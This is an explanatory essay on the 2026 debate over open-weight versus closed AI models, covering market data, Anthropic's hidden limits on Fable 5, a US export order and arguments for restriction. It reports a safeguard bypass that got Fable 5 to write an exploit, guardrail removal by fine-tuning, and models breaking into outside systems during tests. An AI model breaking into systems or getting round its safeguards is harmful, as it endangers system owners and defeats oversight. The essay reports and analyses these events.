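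OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the market, just under 1% in 2025 by Nagle and Yue's estimate. Its figures leave out people who subscribe to ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from a lab and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. Lambert (2026) points out in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Amazon and Microsoft sell access to both open and closed models but don't appear to publish the split. Lambert calls every available measurement of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

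OpenRouter's data leaves out much of the use of open models, as one of Lambert's figures shows. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, said in November that it processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers had customised. OpenRouter's entire traffic in late November was about 36 trillion a day. The Fireworks figure also supports the claim that companies can build on open models without training from scratch, since these customers adapted models that others had paid to train.

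Buyers have less choice among developers than among hosts. Seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and 凤凰网科技 reports that those seven account for 83% of all open-weight tokens there. A customer can run a Chinese model in an American data centre, but depends on a few Chinese companies to release the next one.

### Why many buyers still choose closed models

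Open models had far fewer customers in 2025 than their prices and test scores would predict. Nagle and Yue compared models with similar prices and scores and found that the open ones got 63% to 88% less use. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, yet customers used it far more.

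Nagle and Yue then calculated that average prices would fall by about 70% if every customer of a closed model switched to an open one whenever the open one was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. Scaling up from OpenRouter to the whole market, they put the savings for 2025 at $24.8 billion.

That is an estimate of what buyers could save if benchmarks measured everything they cared about. Nagle and Yue list many reasons buyers might knowingly pay more. Benchmarks may miss qualities such as reliability, companies may have built their software around one model's behavior, and a large supplier is easier to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Other buyers may be misinformed. Some believe that using an open model exposes their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model sends data to China even when it runs on their own servers. Nagle and Yue cannot determine how much each reason matters.

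A reverse calculation gives a much smaller number. If open models had not existed, their users would have spent between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in total on the cheapest closed substitutes. The extra cost is small because relatively few people used open models and because closed labs also sell cheap small models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. This calculation holds closed models' prices fixed, so it leaves out any ceiling that open models put on those prices, which is potentially the larger benefit. Nagle and Yue think cheap open models probably do hold down closed models' prices, but they did not measure the effect.

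Buyers probably stayed with closed models in 2025 because those models were better in ways that the year's question-and-answer tests missed. OpenRouter attributes the 2026 surge in open models partly to their becoming good enough to run agents. If habit or misinformation had been holding buyers back, better open models would not have moved them so quickly. However, OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so other buyers may have moved more slowly.

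A survey that the research firm SlashData ran for Mozilla suggests that the difficulty of switching matters too. Of the developers surveyed, 79% used open models, but only 51% had put one into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. When asked about obstacles, 27% named infrastructure costs, 26% security, privacy or legal compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said the models were not good enough.

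Krikorian warns that customers can get locked in even when the model is open. A layer of software between the user and the model, often called a harness, controls what information the model can access and retain and what actions it can take. A company whose records and working methods are tied to one lab's harness will find it hard to leave, however many open models exist. To prepare for a switch, Krikorian advises developers to store that information in a portable format and keep a second, open model ready.

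### Lower margins and the money for research

Closed labs sell access to their models partly to recover the cost of building them. Suppose the closed model in the invented example costs $2 per task to run. At a price of $10, the lab keeps $8 per task and recovers a $1 billion training bill after 125 million tasks. At $3, it keeps $1 and needs a billion tasks. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that more open models could squeeze OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins just as both prepare to sell shares. Buyers might then pay less now but get slower progress later. Progress in open models could slow too, to the extent that their developers rely on distilling the leading closed ones.

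Labs can make up for lower prices if customers buy enough additional tokens. On OpenRouter, the average price per paid token fell 84% between January and late November 2026, but customers bought 52 times as many tokens, so total spending grew 8.4-fold. Some of that growth came from better models rather than lower prices, and it has slowed. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) puts price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises for each 1% fall in price, at 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.2 in the fourth. At 1.2, a 10% price cut raises use by about 13% but revenue by only 2%, and a lab's profit could still fall because it has to pay for the chips that do the extra work.

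Competition from open models has not visibly hurt frontier labs' revenue so far. Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, while open models were gaining share on OpenRouter. The newsletter Interconnects explains that closed labs make their money at the top end of knowledge work, while open models spread more slowly through the rest of the economy. Buyers see no good open substitute for closed models in that top-end work. Open models can cut a lab's margin only on tasks where they also save buyers money, so they will seriously reduce research budgets only if they become good enough to replace closed models in the most profitable work.

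### Giving away a model to sell what goes with it

Companies made all the heavily used open models in Nagle and Yue's data. A company may have good commercial reasons to give away something so expensive. A model and the chips that run it are complements, meaning that people use them together and want more of one when the other gets cheaper. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a customer will pay $5 for a job that needs both. The chips' owner can charge at most $2 if the model's owner charges $3, but up to $5 if the model is free.

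Nvidia is the clearest example because its chips run most open models, so a good free model brings it customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips, and Forlini suggests that companies running open models could eventually become Nvidia's main customers. Nvidia also releases its own models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was free on OpenRouter in early December and ranked ninth by tokens. Microsoft and Google, which also signed the letter, sell access to open models through their cloud services, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out.

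A free release can therefore strengthen a company that is already large. It can also discourage new competitors, because a startup will struggle to sell a mid-range model when an equally good one is free. And the company can stop releasing models once its rivals have left the market.

Defenders of open models can answer that the company cannot keep the benefit to itself. Amazon can host a model that Google released, and if Google stopped releasing models, customers could keep using the ones they had. Competition among hosts limits what each can charge, as long as they can all get chips. In the example, the owner of the chips can charge $5 only if the customer has nowhere else to rent them. The five hyperscalers own about 70% of the world's AI compute, so open weights could lower the price of the model but leave much of the saving with the companies that own the hardware.

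## The political case for models that no single company or government can withdraw

The political case for open models would stand even if closed models were better and cheaper. The developer of a closed model decides who may use it and for what, and a government can overrule the developer. Advocates regard this control as political power, because people increasingly rely on AI to do their jobs, write software and find out what is going on in the world.

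In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski compares AI to railways, electricity and the internet, which changed who could take part in the economy and who held power in it. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and he thinks many leaders of frontier labs are thoughtful. But he objects that "good intentions are not a governance system". Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but people refused access by a lab have no such remedy.

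Konwinski wants a research commons with enough compute for independent scientists to work near the frontier, not "openness at all costs", so published weights would meet only part of his demand. David Siegel, co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, comes closer to simply defending open models. Writing in Fortune (2026), he warned of "a few firms deciding what the rest of us are permitted to build". Mark Zuckerberg agrees that the biggest risk is one company or government having too much power, and told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that the answer is to "put the technology in everybody's hands". But he wasn't offering to share the compute of Meta's own lab, which used about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

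Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, predicted in a speech at the United Nations that AI assistants would soon mediate nearly all the information people receive (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). "There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system," he said, so a handful of American and Chinese companies could end up shaping the culture and politics of every other country. LeCun wants open models that each country or community can adapt, for the same reason that a democracy needs many newspapers. But adapted versions of one model may all inherit its biases, which would make them less independent of one another than newspapers with different owners can be.

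Like many people who want to restrict open models, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, fears that superintelligent AI could bring doom or a permanent loss of human control. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, and he prefers those that spread power to those that let a small elite decide for everyone. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and identity documents that use cryptography to protect privacy. If everyone can afford good defences, a society needs less central control to stay safe.

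AI models are hard to classify under this scheme because the same model can find a software flaw for its owner to fix or for an attacker to exploit. Buterin accepts some controls on AI. According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, he proposes legal liability for those who build, deploy and use it, and a global "soft pause" mechanism that works through industrial hardware.

### Anthropic's hidden limits on help with AI research

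Konwinski's main example is a policy that Anthropic introduced on 9 June 2026 and changed two days later. On 9 June the company released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, mainly for defending software against attack.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for risky requests. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice.

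Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 worse at helping users build frontier language models, without telling them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the plan from the model's system card, the document in which a lab reports its safety tests. Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or slightly adjust its weights. The policy covered work such as setting up large training runs and designing AI chips. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

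Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company did not want to speed up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. Anthropic later said that it hid the limits so it could release the model quickly, since people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses and making one robust takes time.

The policy angered researchers. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called it "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Will Brown of the open-model startup Prime Intellect took it to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. A developer of open models wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best model in the world to help with his work.

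Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the system card on 11 June. Opus 4.8 would now answer these requests too, and users would see when it did. The restriction stayed, although Willison would have liked Anthropic to drop it entirely.

This is good evidence that a lab can degrade a closed model for selected users who have no reliable way to notice. It is weaker evidence that labs escape all checks, because public criticism changed the policy within two days. But critics knew about the policy only because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card, and they could not have objected to a secret one.

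Open weights protect against part of this, because the developer can't alter a copy that is already on someone else's computer. But the developer can still train a hidden weakness into the model before release, and users may not find it.

### The export-control order of 12 June

The day after Anthropic revised the system card, the US government restricted the whole model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting either version to any country or transferring it to any "foreign person", according to the wording News Times (2026) printed. The order included "deemed exports", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States,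 so it covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

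Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order removed an ability that people could easily get elsewhere.

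The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce often tells companies privately, in "is informed" letters, that a particular sale needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Experts told Reuters that export rules do not cover remote access, which is how Anthropic's customers use its models. They also said Commerce had never before used the power over emerging technologies that a 2018 law gives it.

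More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government on 14 June to lift the order. Four days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether his department had skipped a legally required public process, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability.

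Some observers suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Because Commerce did not publish the order or its evidence, outsiders could not tell whether the suspicion was fair.

The government backed down in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to partners the government had approved. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic added a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more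 than 99% of the time but also interfered with harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models.

In a single evening, customers had lost a product they were paying for, and their contracts could not have prevented it. Most could switch to another model, however. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) estimated that the economic harm would be modest, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and open models were only months behind. A closed competitor was the best substitute. But the limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests that Washington can influence all the American labs at once, and competition among them gives customers little protection against that.

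Anthropic had never published Fable 5's weights, so open models could not keep Fable 5 available, but they did give Anthropic's customers a weaker model to fall back on. Anthropic thinks the remedy is a better legal process, in which the government could block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Advocates of open models reply that a government can change the law, or stretch it as this one arguably did, and they want some capable models to be out of its reach.

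### What a local copy protects

A person or organisation with a local copy of a model can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or receives an order like Lutnick's. The copy also behaves the same way until its owner changes it, which matters to a hospital or laboratory that has spent months testing one version.

Running a model locally can also keep data private. Anthropic, by contrast, stores what users send to Fable 5 and the model's answers for 30 days, or for up to two years if it flags a policy violation. The Decoder reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model for this reason.

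Running a model locally does not make the whole system private. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Buterin describes a local setup and warns readers not to copy it and assume it is secure. He notes that AI has moved from chatbots to agents that may use hundreds of tools on one task. If a local agent searches the web or calls another outside service, the operator sees what it sends.

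Finally, the owner of a copy can change how it behaves. A security researcher, for example, can train it to stop refusing legitimate questions about software flaws.

Someone who owns a copy of a model still depends on others. The model's knowledge goes out of date, and if the developer stops publishing weights, the owner won't get the next version. Running the model takes chips, which eventually wear out and which a government can stop at the border. Owning a copy also doesn't exempt anyone from the law. The ban on Chinese models that US officials considered in July would have applied to an American company's local copies as well as to hosted ones.

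A ban on using local copies would be much harder to enforce than Lutnick's order. He needed only one letter to take a model away from everyone, but if thousands of people had downloaded a model, officials would have to find the copies, and someone who had never told anyone about theirs might keep it. Large companies and public bodies would probably obey the ban anyway, so the difficulty of enforcement protects individuals and small groups more than institutions.

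### Sovereignty, and the dependence on Chinese weights

Outside the United States, the order of 12 June turned a theoretical worry into a political issue. The European Commission called it "a further illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty", according to The Next Web. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. An industry group demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty (European AI Forum, 2026). But Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without the two models because of the security risks they posed.

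The most detailed response, *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) by the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, describes the order as the first real use of a "kill switch" on frontier AI. It also notes that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has had no access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council warns that hosting an American service in a French data centre would not be enough, because the American company would still control the service and have to obey US orders.

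An open-weight model in a European-owned data centre avoids that problem. Mistral, the French developer, uses this as a selling point, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says the company exists to keep AI "outside of centralized control exercised by states or corporations". Mistral stood to gain customers from the shutdown, but customers who run its weights on their own machines can in fact ignore a letter from the US government, at least until they need more American chips.

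The best open weights mostly come from China, which is a difficulty for Europe. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that adopting Chinese models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". It also found that Mistral's models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones and more expensive per token.

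The usual reply is that nobody can recall a model once someone has downloaded it. The Centre for Future Generations considers this a danger, because it also applies to harmful models. But for a government worried about being cut off, the same fact makes Chinese weights very different from an American service. If Beijing told Alibaba to stop publishing, Singapore's existing systems would keep working. They would gradually fall behind, but Singapore would have time to look for a replacement, whereas Anthropic's customers had no such time when it switched off Fable 5.

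The think tank is still right that countries using Chinese weights depend on China for the next model. They also inherit whatever the developer trained into the current one, such as a political slant or a hidden flaw. They can test for these and try to train them out, but without the original data they can't be sure of finding everything.

Both the French council and the Centre for Future Generations therefore want Europe to build its own models. The centre would direct some of the European Union's roughly €2 trillion a year of public purchasing towards European developers of open models, without forcing agencies to buy open models that are clearly worse. Catching up would be very expensive. AI Frontiers points out that Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 was larger than Germany's defence budget, and that Meta's models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. It suggests that Europe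 also build data centres for American labs to use, so that Washington would have something to lose by cutting Europe off.

LeCun proposes sharing the cost. In Project Tapestry, which he helped start, each partner would train a common model on its own data and machines. The partners would exchange only updates to the model's weights, so none would have to hand over its data. Once the model was finished, each could adapt its own copy. LeCun thinks such a model could eventually beat closed models, but the project held its first workshop only in May 2026 and has not yet shown that it can.

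### The comparison with the open internet

Konwinski and LeCun both argue that computing has faced the choice between open and closed systems before, and that openness won. Konwinski recalls that telecommunications and computer companies had strong incentives to make the internet a closed system. It stayed open because of people like Vint Cerf, who helped write the shared rules, or protocols, that networks use to exchange data, and Tim Berners-Lee, who designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Entrepreneurs could then start companies without asking a network owner for permission.

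LeCun's version is about software. He says that in the late 1990s, someone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies like Sun, Dell and Hewlett-Packard, and that open-source software on ordinary hardware then "completely wiped out" all of them. That is too strong, because Dell and Hewlett-Packard went on to sell many servers that ran Linux, the main open-source operating system. But Linux did displace most of the proprietary systems, and LeCun expects open models to displace closed ones in the same way.

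AI may not follow this path, for two reasons. First, a protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so once the internet's protocols were ahead, a closed rival had little chance. A language model is just as useful to its owner if nobody else runs it, so a better closed model can draw users away at any time. Second, Linux improved through thousands of small contributions from people with ordinary computers. Volunteers can fine-tune a published model, but they can't turn it into the next frontier model without a huge amount of compute.

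Open technology did not prevent concentration even where it was widely adopted. Google, Facebook and Amazon built closed services on the open internet, and much of their power comes from data, customers and data centres, which the internet's protocols never covered. Android, which LeCun cites as an open-source success, still gave Google leverage over phone makers. Anyone can use Android's core code, but phone makers also want Google's closed app store. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google for, among other things, requiring phone makers to install its search app and browser to get the store. An AI lab could similarly give away a model but keep control of the harness that customers use with it.

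The open internet made it easier to enter the market and to leave a supplier. Google and Facebook could start without permission from the incumbents. Most people now get their email from a few large companies, but they can move to another provider and still write to everyone they know, because the protocol belongs to nobody. Open models offer a similar freedom to people who are unhappy with a closed service, but using it costs more. An ordinary computer was enough to run a website in the 1990s, while the largest open models need hardware that most people would have to rent from a data centre.

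## The case for restricting the most capable models

Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, which protects its users from a shutdown but also protects anyone who wants to do harm with it. People who argue for restriction mostly accept the benefits of weaker open models. They worry about models that could substantially help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon, or that might act against their users' instructions. In July 2026, analysts writing in Lawfare expected open-weight models to soon hack as well as the OpenAI models that, during a test, had broken into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

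### Why a fault in an open model is harder to correct

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early and detailed version of the argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), where "open-source" describes any model with published weights. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, but that some later models would be. They warned that after a release, "there is no 'undo' function if significant harms materialize".

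Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real obstacle for many casual misusers. But anyone who already has the weights can keep them and post them elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it from everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

People also bypass the guardrails of closed models, usually with a cleverly worded request. The developer can then block that method, and can also screen requests with separate filters like Fable 5's classifiers. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can weaken guardrails by accident when they fine-tune a model for something else, and that standard tests often miss the change. A shorter article by the same authors, *Can open-weight models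 ever be safe?*, reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models from which users have deliberately removed the guardrails, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss.

A company that serves a closed model can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests and close accounts, which no developer can do for copies on other people's machines. But monitoring can be slow. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic each took days or weeks to discover that their own models had broken into outside systems during tests.

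Those break-ins were alignment failures, in which a model pursues a goal in ways its developer did not intend, though nobody asked it to do harm. A lab that fixes such a fault in a closed model can replace the model for every user at once. The developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope people install it. Seger and colleagues point out that malicious users have a reason not to install it. The argument is weaker for alignment faults than for misuse, because honest users want a model that follows instructions. But some of them won't hear about the fault, and others will have built the old version into products they rarely update.

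The weights of a closed model can still be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but warned that data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would get the weights of the most capable models without any guardrails the developer had planned for an open release.

### Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026

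Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, in response to accusations that it wanted one to protect its business. In Anthropic's statement, he said that he considers these models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities, because they cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such models have open weights. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

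Amodei's secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. Here he thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, whichever country they come from. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asks for three other measures:

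- Chip export controls. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips.
- Action against industrial-scale distillation. Amodei says that distillation cannot put China ahead, but can bring it within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips.
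- Mandatory safety testing. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

Only the testing requirement deals directly with the release of weights. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow Chinese developers whether or not they publish their models. Amodei also concedes that stopping distillation is "challenging", because a lab can often identify the accounts responsible only after those accounts have collected a lot of material (The Next Web, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

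Amodei accepts that some powerful open models might pass a safety test. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which might make open weights safer. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. He thinks China might do so, at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest.

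### Why attack may be easier than defence in biology

The signatories of the July letter conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people examining a model will find more of its flaws. Amodei agrees with much of what they wrote about competition and customer control, but rejects the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

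His example is biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop and distribute covid vaccines.

In software, an engineer who finds a flaw can write a fix and send it to millions of machines, so a model that finds flaws quickly helps the defender almost as directly as the attacker. Someone attacking with a virus needs to succeed only once, because the virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to go through clinical trials, factories and clinics. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only that December, and many poorer countries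 waited much longer for doses. A better model could speed up the design but would do much less to speed up testing, manufacturing and distribution.

Amodei presents this as a worry that rigorous testing should settle. Tests would settle only half of the question, because they can measure how much a model helps someone make a weapon but not how quickly a society could vaccinate its population.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the deaths that would result from releasing open models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that releasing them would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping them closed and well guarded. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a disaster. He thinks the models would raise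 the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid, which killed roughly 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires either a larger increase or some chance of a deadlier pandemic. He calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends heavily on how many competent bioterrorists there are.

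Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights would be as large. Yet he would not campaign against releasing these models. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at about 30%, and thinks open models reduce that risk by letting researchers outside the labs study them and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up algorithmic progress by about half, copy themselves and survive without human help, or greatly accelerate research on biological weapons. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people several days, so frontier models may be approaching the first of those thresholds.

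### OpenAI's position

OpenAI supports both open weights and mandatory rules for the most capable models. It signed the July letter and publishes gpt-oss, but keeps its best models closed. Before it signed, a spokesperson told Axios that open source was part of "democratizing access" but belonged within a national framework (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). The spokesperson did not explain how that would work.

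OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on 9 September that Congress should require independent assessments, security measures and incident reports from the handful of labs that develop the most capable systems. Startups and researchers far from the frontier would be exempt. He says that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", since most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. A very capable open model would presumably have to meet the same requirements as a closed one.

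A developer can test the risks of an open model before release by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks. In 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, tested it this way and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. On a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, did about as well.

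OpenAI could therefore argue that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if every developer compares its model with the latest one already out, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI judged its own model without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

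### A delay between closed and open release

Most researchers who argue for restriction don't want to keep every powerful model closed permanently. Seger and colleagues wrote that some models should not have open weights "at least not initially". A lab could first offer a model through its own service, give researchers and auditors deeper access, and publish the weights once society had better defences or the lab had better safeguards. In 2019, OpenAI similarly released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest.

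Özcan and colleagues would replace a fixed delay with conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. Developers would publish weights only when they had credible evidence that the risks were manageable. For the riskiest models, only verified users might get the weights, and only for approved purposes, as researchers get restricted access to medical databases. Any of those users could leak the weights, so the arrangement would work only while the group stayed small and careful.

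Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier models can help people secure important systems before dangerous capabilities become widespread. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos 5 to selected organisations follows the same idea, though Anthropic has not promised to publish the weights later.

Whether withholding a model helps depends on whom it delays most. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders look for a substitute after a lab withholds a dangerous model. They might steal the weights, distil the model or wait for a rival's release. Attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

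If a group finds substitutes for a model at rate λ, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Publishing the weights helps only those who would otherwise still lack a substitute. After one year, that group includes 39% of sophisticated attackers, 50% of defenders, and nearly 100% of opportunists, people with few resources who would misuse a model only if they could get it easily. Withholding the weights therefore hinders opportunists most, and it can delay defenders longer than it delays a hostile state.

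A window for selected defenders gives them a head start only if they finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the attackers' rate. Suppose the defenders need six months on average, an invented figure, so that μ is 2. A six-month window then succeeds 52% of the time and a one-year window 64%. Even if the lab never published the weights, the figure would reach only 68%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders needed three months on average, a six-month window would succeed 74% of the time. In this example, helping defenders work twice as fast is worth more than doubling the length of the window.

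Nobody has measured these rates. When Commey varied the assumptions, each of four options came out best in some cases: controlled access, a period when defenders get access first, open weights with guardrails, and open weights with almost no guardrails. To justify a delay, a lab or government would have to estimate how soon each group could get a comparable model elsewhere.

### Four policies that people often confuse

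Arguments about "restricting open models" often run together four policies that have different supporters.

| Policy | Who supports it | Who opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on open weights as a category | No major lab | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| A ban on Chinese models | Some US officials, at least for particular models | Anthropic and many signatories of the July letter |
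| Tests before release | Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind, with different rules | Some defenders of open models, if the tests cover them |
| A lab's choice to keep its own model closed | Anthropic for all its Claude models, OpenAI and Google for their best ones | Free software advocates, on principle |

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes one early critic of open models who called open-source AI "uniquely dangerous", and another, Gary Marcus, who thought that how to regulate it was the most important unresolved near-term issue. But regulation need not mean banning all open models, and Seger and colleagues proposed withholding only some highly capable ones.

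The proposals against Chinese models in July 2026 concerned their origin and alleged distillation as well as safety. According to Just Security, officials considered using emergency economic powers, banning the models from government systems and sending warning letters. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the White House preferred bans on specific models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese ones. That lobbying appears to conflict with their public positions. Forlini notes that Brockman made clear in an interview that he opposed a ban, though he didn't say so directly. By mid-October there was no blanket ban, although Zhou describes bans on government purchases as part of Washington's response.

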